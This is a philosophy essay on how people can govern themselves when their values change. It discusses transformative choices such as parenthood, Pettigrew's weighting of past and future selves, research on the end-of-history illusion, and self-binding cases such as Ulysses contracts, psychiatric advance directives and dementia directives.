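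People rarely revise their values this methodically, and the process needn't be smooth. Martin draws on the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that people absorb new experiences easily during settled periods, which are interrupted by crises that force them to reorganise. For Martin, unity is something a person works towards and needn't have at every stage. He counts change as development when the person becomes better able to deal with conflicts. On this view, Ines's divided year at 27 could be part of a well-run life. But greater complexity isn't always progress. If Ines fell ill at 50 and gave up everything except her family and one kind of case, her life would be simpler, and she might be governing it very well.

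She can also revise the method. If she notices that she judges cases harshly when she is tired, she can give less weight to judgments she makes late at night. But following the method could also lead her to abandon it. Suppose she reflects carefully and concludes that a certain teacher is wiser than she is about everything, so from now on she should adopt whatever values he recommends. She has followed the method up to that point, just as a parliament could follow its own rules while voting to abolish elections. Her later values would still come from a procedure she once endorsed, but she would no longer be the one revising them. So the method can change a great deal and still work, as long as she can tell when it is going wrong.

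### Openness to reasons

Evanston (2023), in *Perpetual Openness*, thinks the fullest kind of autonomy requires something close to that ability. Evanston distinguishes governing from the self, which means acting on the self one already has, from governing the self, which means deciding what that self will be. A person with a stable core may govern from the self very well. But her core came from her upbringing and temperament, and if she simply accepts it, she is governed by something she never decided on.

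Since nobody can choose all her values from scratch, Evanston proposes that a person stay permanently open to feedback about how she has been passive in becoming who she is. She has to take the question "Who will I be?" seriously and try to answer it well. Evanston thinks this presupposes an objective standard for good answers, so this seemingly self-absorbed project requires her to engage sincerely with other people and the world.

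Someone who doubts that values have an objective standard could still accept much of this. Ines doesn't need a theory of objective value to see reason to reconsider a value when she learns that it rests on a false belief, that it harms people she cares about, or that she took it over from her father without noticing.

Of the four candidates, openness is the hardest to give up without losing what it was meant to secure. Ines can change how she practises it, for example by learning whose criticism to trust or by not reconsidering her career in the middle of a trial. A mother who refuses to discuss abandoning her children can still be open in the relevant sense, if she would notice evidence that she was harming them. But if Ines became unable to respond to any reason against her values, she couldn't correct a mistake in them, including the mistake of having closed herself off.

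However, openness alone is not enough. When a colleague tells Ines that she has become too soft on her clients, she needs other values to judge whether that change is good or bad. Some of those values must also last long enough for her to finish an appeal. Since Evanston is describing the fullest kind of autonomy, perpetual openness is better understood as an ideal than as a requirement for governing oneself at all.

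Openness also doesn't guarantee that Ines will keep any particular value. She could change so many for good reasons that by 60 she has only two of her original hundred values left. If she had closed her mind at 22, she might still have all of them, including the wish to see offenders suffer.

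## How to choose when the choice will change one's values

Openness lets Ines respond to reasons for changing her values as she encounters them. But some decisions are likely to change her values, and she has to make them before she knows how the change will turn out. At 34, she is deciding whether to have a child. She likes working late on appeals and seeing her brother on Sundays. She has watched several friends become parents and, within a year, care more about their child than about anything they cared about before.

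The standard theory of rational choice tells her to choose the option with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an option and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(o | a) is how likely *o* is if she chooses *a*, and U(o) is how much she values *o*. The formula uses only one set of values. If having a child would replace her present values, she has two sets to choose from, and the best option may depend on which she uses. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, discusses the same problem for someone deciding whether to adopt.

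One sceptical response is that a deeper value, such as a wish for pleasure, stays the same throughout. Pettigrew doubts that there is such a value in the adoption case, because the same constant preference would have to count against parenthood beforehand and in favour of it afterwards.

Another response is to ask which values the person would prefer to have. This helps Giang, a character in Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves*, who values seriousness in everything but wishes he valued frivolity a little more, so he has a reason to spend time with his friend Gail, who has the balance he wants. This response helps Ines less, because a mother who cares most about her child usually also wants to. Ines's preferences about her own values would change too, and she would again have to choose between two sets of preferences.

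### What Ines can't know beforehand

The philosopher L. A. Paul thinks Ines has a further problem because she can't know how much she would value being a parent. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul, 2015) starts from Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who has learned every physical fact about colour from inside a black-and-white room. Mary still doesn't know what it is like to see red, so she can't tell whether she will find it joyful or frightening.

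Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person has to undergo it to know what it is like, and personally transformative if it radically changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing her core preferences. Tasting Vegemite for the first time is usually transformative only in the first way, but Paul thinks that having a first child is transformative in both ways for most people.

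People in Ines's position often try to imagine what having a child would be like for them. Paul argues that a choice made this way isn't rational, whichever option they choose, because they can't put even a rough value on the outcome. Babysitting a niece is too different from being a parent to help. Rules for choosing under ignorance don't help either. Under the maximin rule, for example, Ines would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but she would need to know how bad the worst outcomes are. Paul sets moral reasons aside and allows that other considerations could outweigh what parenthood would be like.

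The blog post *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025) disputes this, arguing that people can make the decision rationally. For example, Ines could distinguish having a child and loving it from having a child and regretting it, then use other parents' reports to estimate how likely each is. Paul replies that knowing Vegemite will taste "delicious" doesn't tell someone how intense the experience will be. That seems too strict, since parents can compare their experience with things Ines already knows. If a colleague says she would give up the job she spent ten years fighting for rather than miss her daughter's childhood, Ines learns something about how intense the experience can be.

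In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul also worries that someone who decides on the basis of statistics about other people is no longer choosing from her own point of view. But Ines also relies on other people's reports when she takes a medicine whose side effects she has never felt, and the decision is still hers. She can use such reports to predict the values she will have, but not to determine whether she should side with those values.

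Paul proposes that people choose for the sake of discovery. Ines should ask whether she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she would become. Discovery can be worth having even if the experience is hard, so she needn't predict whether she would enjoy it. She can also reasonably prefer not to find out.

This gives Ines a question that her present values can answer, but she can't decide from curiosity alone. She could also discover something by emigrating or entering a convent, and she would still have to decide which discovery deserves the next twenty years. She might also satisfy most of her curiosity in the first few months, but the child would still need her for many years.

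### A weighted sum of selves

Pettigrew proposes that we think of a person as a group of successive selves, like artisans who each make a different part of the same clock. The self making the decision should use a weighted average of the utilities of past, present and future selves, but only its own probabilities.

Suppose that, by her present values, Ines scores parenthood 3 and childlessness 7. If she became a parent, she would score parenthood 9. If she stayed childless, she would keep her present values. Let *w* be the weight on her present values and 1 − *w* the weight on those of her later self, leaving past selves aside for now. Parenthood then scores 3*w* + 9(1 − *w*), and childlessness scores 7 whatever the weight:

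| Weight on present values | Parenthood | Childlessness | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | Childlessness |
| 1/2 | 6 | 7 | Childlessness |
| 1/3 | 7 | 7 | Neither |
| 1/5 | 7.8 | 7 | Parenthood |
| 0 | 9 | 7 | Parenthood |

The two options tie at *w* = 1/3, so parenthood scores higher only if Ines's later self counts for more than twice as much as her present one. As a mother, Ines might give childlessness a score of 1, but the sum excludes that score because that mother will never exist if Ines stays childless.

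Uncertainty makes parenthood harder to justify. If there is only an 80% chance that her values would change in this way, and a 20% chance that she would keep scoring parenthood 3, its total falls to 7.8 − 4.8*w*. Parenthood then has the higher total only if *w* is below 1/6.

### What could fix the weights

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, points out that the only rational constraint Pettigrew puts on the weights is that they add up to one. Ines could therefore justify either choice by picking a suitable weight. Pettigrew agrees that rationality allows this, but thinks some weights are more reasonable than others. He thinks a person should give more weight to selves more closely connected to her present self by shared memories and similar values. This helps guard against alienation and stops her from abandoning her values whenever others would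 be easier to satisfy.

Burri tests this with Pettigrew's example of Fernando, who can commit a tenth of his pension to charity but knows that when he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Connectedness favours his present, charitable self. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. Connectedness favours the portraits in her case, although it seems reasonable for her to give more weight to her later, better values. Pettigrew's theory can allow for this if moral quality is one of the considerations that affect the weights, but then those considerations guide the decision and the weighted sum only records the result.

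Weighting selves by connectedness also means, oddly, that the more parenthood would change Ines, the less her happiness as a mother would count. Yet she would live with the decision as that mother for decades. Weighting selves by how long they last would heavily favour the mother, and it is hard to see why a person's present connections should always matter more than how long she will have to live with the result.

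The sum also assumes that we can compare the scores of different selves. If Ines became more effusive after having a child, her 9 might be equivalent to only a 7.5 now. The weight at which the choice changes would then be 1/9 instead of 1/3. If her 9 were equivalent to only a 6.5 now, no weighting would favour parenthood.

The zero-one rule puts the scores on a common scale by giving each self's best outcome a 1 and its worst a 0. But this treats someone who cares passionately about everything the same as someone who hardly cares about anything. A better method is to find something whose importance to Ines hasn't changed, such as avoiding a migraine, and measure other things against it. She might find several such things, since parents still dislike migraines and enjoy a good dinner. The resulting comparison would be rough, and probably not precise enough to distinguish a turning point of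 1/3 from one of 1/4.

### What past selves are owed

Counting past selves could also change the result. Childlessness won 7 to 6 when only Ines's present and later selves counted, with equal weights. Suppose that at 22 she longed for children and would have scored parenthood 9 and childlessness 3. If her past self gets a weight of 0.2 and her present and later selves get 0.4 each, parenthood wins 6.6 to 6.2.

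In the Open for Debate post, Pettigrew suggests that people may owe this kind of consideration to past selves whose sacrifices put them where they are now. At 22 Ines gave up her weekends to study, and at 34 she enjoys the career this made possible. But she probably couldn't repay this debt by having a child. She studied to become a lawyer, so if she owes her younger self anything, she presumably owes it to her to make good use of her training. Pettigrew's character Blandine spent years wanting to play in a band and now cares only about particle physics. If her friends invited her to join their new band, it would be strange for her to give up physics out of gratitude to her teenage self, who wouldn't be there to enjoy the music.

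A past value can still be useful evidence. If Ines stopped wanting children because her first employer treated mothers badly, she may have adapted to a restriction that no longer applies. She would then have a reason to reconsider, though her earlier desire would have no authority of its own over her present choice.

### Why later satisfaction is cheap evidence

Parents often tell people like Ines that they will be glad they had a child. The parents may well be right, but Ines's gladness wouldn't show that she had chosen well, because having the child would produce the values by which she judged the choice.

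Pettigrew gives the example of Deborah, who wants a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She also knows that if she conceives now, she will probably love that child so much that she wouldn't swap it for the healthy child she could have had. She can predict that she would be glad she hadn't waited, but that is a terrible reason not to wait.

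Other people can exploit the same effect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that nudging people towards a choice is acceptable if they would, by their own judgment, be happy with it afterwards. Pettigrew describes an objection from Paul and Sunstein. Suppose a government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push a man into adopting a child, which he firmly opposes. He comes to adore the child, and when he learns what the government did, he says he is grateful. The government's action passes Sunstein and Thaler's test, although it plainly interfered with his autonomy. Bratman's appeal to expected regret has a similar weakness when the regret comes from new values.

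Giving a lot of weight to later values makes the problem worse. Suppose a pill would make Ines want only to sit in a particular chair. She would score that life 0 by her present values, but 10 after taking the pill. If her present values had a weight of only 1/5 and her later values 4/5, that life would score 8 overall, higher than both parenthood and childlessness. Hardly anyone would think she ought to take the pill, so either her present values need more weight or some later values shouldn't count.

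In some cases, a person would later disapprove of whichever option she chose. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so she would think the book poor and wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards and wish she had. She has to decide on some basis other than later approval, such as whether better taste is worth a disappointing book.

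However, later selves often know things that earlier ones don't, which is a good reason to listen to them. Their advice is better evidence than their gladness. Deborah may be glad to have her child and still tell a friend with the virus to wait. If mothers who once felt as Ines does now would advise her to have a child, knowing what they gave up, that counts for more than their happiness with their own children. It isn't conclusive, since their new values may affect their advice too.

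### How well people foresee their own changes

This all assumes that Ines can roughly predict how she would change. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) found that people of all ages expect to change much less over the next ten years than slightly older people report having changed over the last ten. The study had more than 19,000 participants, aged 18 to 68 and mostly women. Most were recruited through the website of a popular television show.

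In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten of Schwartz's values. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to ten years later. The researchers compared, for example, the changes 30-year-olds predicted with those 40-year-olds reported. The predicted changes were smaller at every age, though the gap narrowed among older people. A study of personality with 7,519 people had a similar result. In a third study, 7,130 people said whether their best friend and their favourite music, food, holiday and hobby had changed or would change. Again, people expected less change than older people remembered.

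In a smaller study, 170 people said they would pay, on average, $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago within the next week. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, thought this comparison unfair because people know what became of their old favourite, and may have disliked its later albums or already seen it many times.

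Jarrett's main criticism was that nobody had followed the participants to see how much they actually changed, so they might have exaggerated their past changes. Quoidbach and colleagues had tried to rule this out for personality with a separate survey that 3,808 Americans answered twice, about nine years apart. The agreement between earlier and later ratings, which is higher when people change less, was .52 for the actual change in this survey, .51 for the change the original participants remembered and .65 for the change they predicted. This suggests that people remembered their past changes accurately but underestimated their future ones. But some of the measured change was probably noise, as in the Dutch panel, and there is much less noise when someone rates her present and future selves in one sitting. People may therefore have changed less than .52 suggests, which would make their predictions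 closer to the truth.

The science writer Berreby reports a different objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Suppose someone thinks that each of her five favourites has a 30% chance of changing. Her best guess about each is that it will stay the same, so she answers "same" five times. This is not a mistake, even though she expects one or two changes overall and thinks there is an 83% chance of at least one. The objection doesn't apply to another study, which also found a gap when it asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person".

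In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (2017), Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky later tracked 155 American students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. They confirmed that people predict less change than they later remember. But both were smaller than the measured change, so memory wasn't as accurate as the original study had suggested. The only measure that didn't fit this pattern was the longer of their two personality questionnaires, which gave more consistent answers when people repeated it. This supports the suspicion that some of the apparent change is noise.

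Noise can't easily explain their other main finding, that people mostly failed to foresee getting worse. In the first group, students whose personality ratings fell by an average of 12 points out of 100 had expected them to rise by almost 4. Those whose ratings rose by 13 points had expected a rise of about 8.

Researchers disagree more about life satisfaction. *Is there an 'end of history illusion' for life satisfaction?* (Harris and Busseri, 2019) found that, of 2,390 Americans, 36% expected too little change over about nine years, 26% expected too much and 38% were accurate. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reanalysed data from the same survey and found that, on average, people underestimated how much they would change. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) reported a similar result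 when it ignored the direction of change. On a scale from 0 to 10, people predicted an average change of 0.82 points and experienced 0.97. When it took direction into account, it found that younger and middle-aged people had expected too much improvement. These findings are compatible, since a minority can make errors large enough to move the average.

People also seem to underestimate how much others change. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. Respondents rated personality as changing less than almost everything else, but data on 166,971 people in four countries showed that it changes about as much as life satisfaction or self-esteem, and often more.

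There is strong evidence that people expect less change than they remember, but weaker evidence that they badly underestimate real changes in their values. Even so, Ines should be careful about assuming in her calculation that her values will stay the same if she stays childless. Suppose that by 50 she would score childlessness 5 instead of 7. Its total would then be 7*w* + 5(1 − *w*), and the two options would tie at *w* = 1/2 instead of 1/3.

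### Whether deferring is a kind of submission

If Ines has a child because her later self would love it, she may seem to be obeying someone who doesn't share her values. Paul told Quartz, in *A philosopher who studies life changes says our biggest decisions can never be rational*, that after becoming a parent she was "metaphysically the same person" but "a different self."

But the mother wouldn't be a stranger to Ines. She would remember the appeals and the Sundays with her brother, and she would still owe the bank money. Ines can care about what happens to the mother for the same reasons she cares about her own old age. If this concern is part of her present standpoint, Ines governs herself when she acts on it, even if it leads her to do something she wouldn't otherwise want to do.

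The weighted sum may count Ines's happiness as a mother twice. If she already took that happiness into account when she scored parenthood 3, adding the mother's 9 counts it again. If she didn't, the weight should reflect how much it matters to her now. A weight that somebody else chose, or that she took from a book, would bring values into her decision that she had no part in choosing. She can use the sum to see what her concern for her later self implies, but not to decide how concerned to be.

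Deferring completely would be much harder to defend as self-governance, because Ines's own standpoint would affect the decision only through her choice to defer. If she gave her present values no weight, she would choose whichever life produced the most satisfied person, and would have to take the pill.

Someone who ignores her later values still governs herself when she decides, but she may have trouble carrying out her decision. Pettigrew's character Aneri, who is choosing between police work and conservation, knows that police officers tend to become more conformist. If she joined the police to reform it from within, without considering how the job would change her, she might lose interest in reform before she had the rank to pursue it. Her plan would have depended on values she had good reason to think she would lose.

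Ignoring her later values needn't cause Ines the same trouble. If she stays childless because of her present values, and they last, the mother who would have loved the child will never exist, and no later self will have to live with a decision she disagrees with. But if her values change, she may be disappointed at 50. So besides asking mothers for advice, she has good reason to ask older women who felt as she does now and decided not to have children.

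## When an earlier self tries to bind a later one

If Ines worries that her values will change, she could try to stop her later self from acting on the new ones. Ulysses did something similar when he sailed past the sirens. His crew tied him to the mast, put wax in their ears and ignored him when he begged them to let him go. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

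### The man at the mast

Bratman denies that Ulysses governs himself while he is tied up, however well the plan works. In a note, he considers cases, credited to Callard and Jennifer Morton, in which a lapse in self-governance leads to changes that help a person govern herself later. Ulysses seems to be such a case, since without the rope he could not have continued his voyage and governed himself later. Bratman answers that the later self-governance begins after the lapse, although we might "by courtesy" date it from the lapse itself.

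*Ulysses Contracts* (2002) takes the opposite view, that the rope protected Ulysses's autonomy and his plans for the future. On this view, he used the rope to carry out his own decision. A woman under general anaesthetic decides nothing during her operation, yet it would be odd to say that she had stopped running her life. But unlike Ulysses, she doesn't object during the procedure. If she woke up and told the surgeons to stop, her earlier consent wouldn't obviously settle what they should do.

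Ferrero distinguishes precommitments like the rope from ordinary decisions. Someone who acts on a past decision is in rational control when she acts, whereas a precommitment manipulates her by adding something unrelated to the merits of the action. Ferrero's *Making Up One's Self* is more favourable to advance arrangements, provided that the person sees them as the start of one extended activity and not as a way to produce a single later act. This description fits Ines if she books a ten o'clock taxi before going to the party, because she still has to walk out to it, but it fits Ulysses less well, since the rope leaves him nothing to do. *Ulysses’ will* similarly treats the use of external constraints as genuine self-control but not as willpower.

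It seems fair to say that Ulysses ran his voyage better because he was tied up for part of it, and that he wasn't governing himself while tied up. But this doesn't explain why the crew should obey his earlier order rather than his later one.

### The Russian nobleman

Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think he has ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks for her consent to revoke the document.

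Parfit contrasts this with a promise never to give a smoker cigarettes, even if he begs for them. The smoker can't cancel that promise by begging, because addiction clouds his judgment, and Parfit thinks extraordinary temptation has the same effect on Ulysses. But nothing clouds the Russian's judgment, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. If his wife accepts this, she can think she is still bound only if she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, who in a sense no longer exists. Her promise would then be like one made to a friend who has since died, which nobody can cancel.

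Beck (1989) replies in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit also thinks a person's promises can bind only his present self. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away his inheritance. If he is the same self, he can release his wife from her promise. So Parfit's argument treats them as the same self when the young man signs, but as different selves when the middle-aged man asks for the land back.

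Beck adds that the wife has presumably changed too over twenty years or so, and may no longer be bound by her promise. Her husband has also kept many of his memories, projects and character traits, and she made the promise to him, not only to the socialist in him. If losing his ideals really amounted to dying, she would be his widow and would have no say, because the document gives one only to his wife.

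Beck's objection makes it hard to defend the wife's refusal as loyalty to an earlier self. She could still refuse for other reasons. The peasants may have built houses because they expected to get the land, or she may think that giving it to them is right. But neither reason depends on what her husband used to want. His claim that his ideals were essential to him doesn't settle the matter either, because his view of what is essential may have changed along with the ideals.

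### Asking doctors to overrule a later refusal

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of mania or depression, usually with periods of recovery in between. A severe episode can take away a person's capacity to make treatment decisions, but this capacity typically returns when she recovers. Some people therefore write a self-binding directive, also called a Ulysses contract, which asks clinicians to treat them during a future episode even if they refuse.

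Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008. Based on the account in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, which compares three European countries, the process works roughly like this:

1. A patient aged 16 or over writes the directive while she is well, together with the professional who treats her. An independent physician checks that she has the mental capacity to do so.
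2. She describes the circumstances in which clinicians must treat her against her will, and which treatments they should use.
3. She sets a maximum length for the treatment and the conditions under which it must stop.
4. If those circumstances arise and she refuses treatment, her clinicians must get legal authorisation before they can overrule her.

Potthoff, Finke and colleagues (2022), in *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, note that a person can't revoke such a directive in the circumstances she wrote it for. If she could, it would fail when she needed it. But the Dutch authorisation procedure can take more than four weeks, and someone in a manic episode could spend her savings in a weekend. In an interview study, van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) report that very few people in the Netherlands have a directive.

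England is adopting a broader measure. According to Irwin Mitchell's *What should we look out for with the new Mental Health Act*, a 2025 law requires health service bodies to help patients write "advance choice documents." Substantial changes are not expected before 2027, according to Camden Council's *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

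*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyses the largest survey of patients' views on these directives. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK emailed a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The analysis covers answers from 932 people who reported a professional diagnosis of bipolar disorder. One question was whether it was a good idea for a person to have her advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness." Of the 932, 77% said definitely or probably yes, 13% said neither yes nor no, and 10% said probably or definitely no.

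The next question asked why. After setting aside unclear answers, the researchers had 565 explanations, and many gave more than one reason:

| Reason or concern | In favour (463 people) | Ambivalent (37) | Against (65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illness distorts my thinking | 89% | 22% | 12% |
| My thinking is still valid when I am ill | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Practical benefits, such as getting treatment or lowering suicide risk | 13% | 5% | 2% |
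| Harm to rights, respect or autonomy | Under 1% | 19% | 40% |
| Problems with writing or applying the directive | 14% | 97% | 51% |

Supporters mostly cited the difference between how they think when they are well and when they are ill, and much less often the damage an episode might do. Some described an episode as becoming a different person. One said they already gave staff permission to detain them when necessary, adding, "It gives back the power to me." Opponents often denied that illness made their decisions worthless. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human," and claimed a right to make bad decisions. Another enjoyed being manic and called it a happy and productive state in which life moved on in important ways.

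We can't tell from the survey how common these views are among people with bipolar disorder in general. Only about 6% of the people on the mailing list completed a questionnaire, counting carers, and those who did were mostly white, female and well educated. People interested in planning ahead were probably more likely to reply. The question also began with the statement that "some people" think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement.

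A more serious problem is that the question didn't mention forced treatment. People can use a care plan to ask doctors to keep them out of hospital as well as to admit them, and at least one opponent worried about a patient whose plan was to stay at home. So some of the 77% may have wanted protection from treatment. The written reasons are better evidence, because many respondents wrote that other people should overrule a sick person's refusal. Many of those surveyed also had relevant experience, since 62% had been in hospital for their mental health and 34% had been detained. Supporters were somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained, at 36% against 25%, though the second figure comes from only 16 people.

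Most respondents seemed to assume that doctors would use a directive only once the person had lost the capacity to decide. Twelve worried about how anyone could be sure that the person had lost it. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities goes further and rejects both capacity assessments and involuntary treatment. Gergel and colleagues reply that a directive can be a way to exercise legal capacity. That is a strong reply for people who want a directive, but it doesn't justify imposing the same treatment on the respondent who likes being manic.

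The directive doesn't obviously protect self-governance, even for people who want one. *Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005) argues that it protects authenticity and not self-control, which fits Bratman's view of Ulysses. In *Binding the Self* (2023), Franklin-Hall argues that a person has the authority to bind herself only insofar as her earlier instructions better express the values still attributable to her than her later instructions do. This condition explains why a directive might bind someone who wants to stay alive but becomes suicidal in every depression. The Russian's case is different because his earlier socialist values are no longer his.

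### Margo and Mr O'Connor

A person with dementia won't return to their earlier self and say whether others did the right thing, a safeguard that people with bipolar disorder usually have. *Interpreting and Improving Advanced Directives for Dementia Patients* (Bae, 2018) describes the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's best-known example. Margo had advanced dementia, and a medical student who spent time with her called her "one of the happiest people I have known." Dworkin supposes that she had earlier signed a directive refusing everything except palliative care if she developed dementia. If she now caught pneumonia, her doctors would have to choose between following her directive and prolonging her contented life.

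Dworkin thought they should follow the directive. Franklin-Hall explains that Dworkin distinguished experiential interests, such as having pleasant experiences, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life good and partly depend on the person's own convictions. Margo's enjoyment serves her experiential interests. But she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole, so Dworkin thought we should look back to the last view she had.

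Dworkin gave a similar argument about autonomy, which he thought matters because it allows people to live by their own convictions. The idea that people know best what is good for them does not explain why we let them smoke when they know it is bad for them. On Dworkin's view, Margo's directive is still an exercise of her autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* calls this precedent autonomy, which means carrying out a decision that a patient made in anticipation of her current circumstances.

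The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that doctors should consider an incompetent patient's present interests. These depend on her present capacities, so dignity or privacy can't matter to her welfare if she can no longer care about them. On this view, Margo should get the antibiotics because she enjoys her life. Dresser also points out that people often sign directives with mistaken ideas about life with dementia.

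Dresser's view is convincing about Margo's pleasure, but it implies that nothing from her past can affect her interests. Franklin-Hall imagines that a scholar forgets his last book because of dementia, and someone then destroys the manuscript. The scholar wouldn't suffer, but destroying it still seems to harm him.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that, contrary to Dworkin's claims, many people with dementia can still generate critical interests and still have the capacity for autonomy. Someone in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may have no view of her life as a whole, but she can still think that something is worth doing, say why, and feel proud or ashamed of how she does it. Jaworska thinks this is enough for the patient's present values to count as anyone else's would. In later work, she required only a lasting emotional concern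 for something.

One of Jaworska's examples is Mr O'Connor, a deeply religious man who had always thought it wrong to refuse lifesaving treatment. Alzheimer's disease gradually took away his ability to follow complex reasoning, and most of his religious beliefs faded. His wife has died, and he says he is ready to die too. His earlier self wants treatment and his later self might refuse it, so siding with the earlier self doesn't always mean letting the patient die. Jaworska thinks his present values should guide his care as long as he can still value things.

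Franklin-Hall objects that Jaworska's later view makes a patient's former values irrelevant until she loses the capacity to care about anything, when they all become relevant again. He imagines Ms Bell, who always wanted to keep certain heirlooms in the family but now, with dementia, happily gives them to neighbours. On Jaworska's view, keeping the heirlooms has no bearing on Ms Bell's interests at 85, because she still cares about making people happy. If she cares about nothing at 88, keeping them matters again. That seems strange, since nothing has happened between 85 and 88 to make the heirlooms more important to her.

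He proposes judging each value separately. A former value keeps some authority if the person is no longer "answerable" for having dropped it, because she has lost the ability to understand or appreciate why she held it. Her present values also count. If Mr O'Connor can't grasp his old faith, he hasn't changed his mind about it, so his carers should give weight to both his faith and his grief.

To balance the two, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person as she was just before her illness. We show her what her life is like now and ask what she would want if she were about to take her impaired self's place. The healthy Margo might drop her directive once she saw how happy she would be, or she might stand by it. Her family would have to guess, and they could easily mistake their own wishes for hers. But the question at least corrects for mistaken ideas about dementia without ignoring what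 she believed.

None of this makes Margo self-governing now. Like a will, her directive would extend her influence to a time when she can't exercise control herself. That gives her doctors some reason to follow it, but they also have a strong reason not to let a happy woman die of a treatable illness.

### What separates the cases

| Case | Do the earlier values return? | Can the later person value things? | Was the change a considered revision? |
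|---|---|---|---|
| Ulysses | Yes, once he is out of earshot | Yes, but the song distorts his judgment | No |
| Severe manic episode | Usually, on recovery | Often, but with impaired judgment | Usually not |
| Russian nobleman | Probably not | Yes | Possibly, and he can answer for it |
| Margo | No | Probably not, though she enjoys things | No |
| Mr O'Connor | No | Yes, in a simpler way | No, if he can't understand his former faith |

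If the earlier values return, the person can say afterwards whether her helpers were right, and can rewrite her instructions before the next episode. Her approval is also better evidence than the gratitude of a man whom the government has manipulated into adopting a child, because treatment restores the values she judges by rather than creating them. But mania comes back too, so if returning were enough to justify following a directive, a manic person could write one telling her friends to ignore her whenever she was calm. We also need a reason to think that one of the two states impairs her judgment.

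A helper who enforces the earlier self's wishes overrides more when the later person can still value things. If Margo can't, the helper isn't overruling any present view she has of how she should live, though her pleasure still counts. Mr O'Connor does have such a view, so ignoring it would be a more serious intrusion.

A revision can deserve respect without being wise or even deliberate. Franklin-Hall mentions Don, who once wanted to stay a bachelor for life and now loves being a husband and father. Don's old view seems alien to him, but he can still see its appeal and say why he no longer holds it. The Russian may be able to do the same. He may have watched a neighbour's tenants fail on plots too small to live on, or he may just have grown fond of comfort. His wife could fairly criticise the second kind of change, but it would still be his own.

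A rule that always favoured the earlier self would treat Don, the Russian and Ines as though they were ill. Suppose that at 22 Ines gave her brother her savings, told him to give them away if she ever defended a criminal, and made him promise to ignore any change of mind. At 32 she explains what she has learned about prison and asks for the money. Under this rule, he would have to give it away, which would penalize her for what she has learned.

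The rule also raises a problem about values the earlier self had already given up. At 12 the Russian may have looked forward to being a great landowner, an ambition he gave up when he became a socialist. If earlier values always take priority, his wife should follow the boy's wishes and let her husband keep the estates. The rule would also prevent anyone from updating a directive, even though a common worry in the UK survey was that directives would go out of date.

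A rule that always favoured the later self would be no better, since the crew would have to untie Ulysses. Time limits reduce the harm from mistakes in either direction. Ulysses was tied up only until the ship had passed the sirens, and a Dutch directive must state when treatment ends. But the Russian's promise has no end date, and if doctors withhold Margo's antibiotics, they can't reverse the result.

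An earlier self also needs more than foresight of the change to justify binding a later one. Ulysses predicted that he would beg, but the Russian also predicted that his ideals would fade, and Ines at 22 might have predicted that defence lawyers would win her over. Ulysses's crew also knew that the song lured everyone who heard it, whatever their reasons for sailing, and that its effect would end when the ship was out of earshot. The Russian's wife has no comparable evidence against her husband, and she can ask him why he wants the land.
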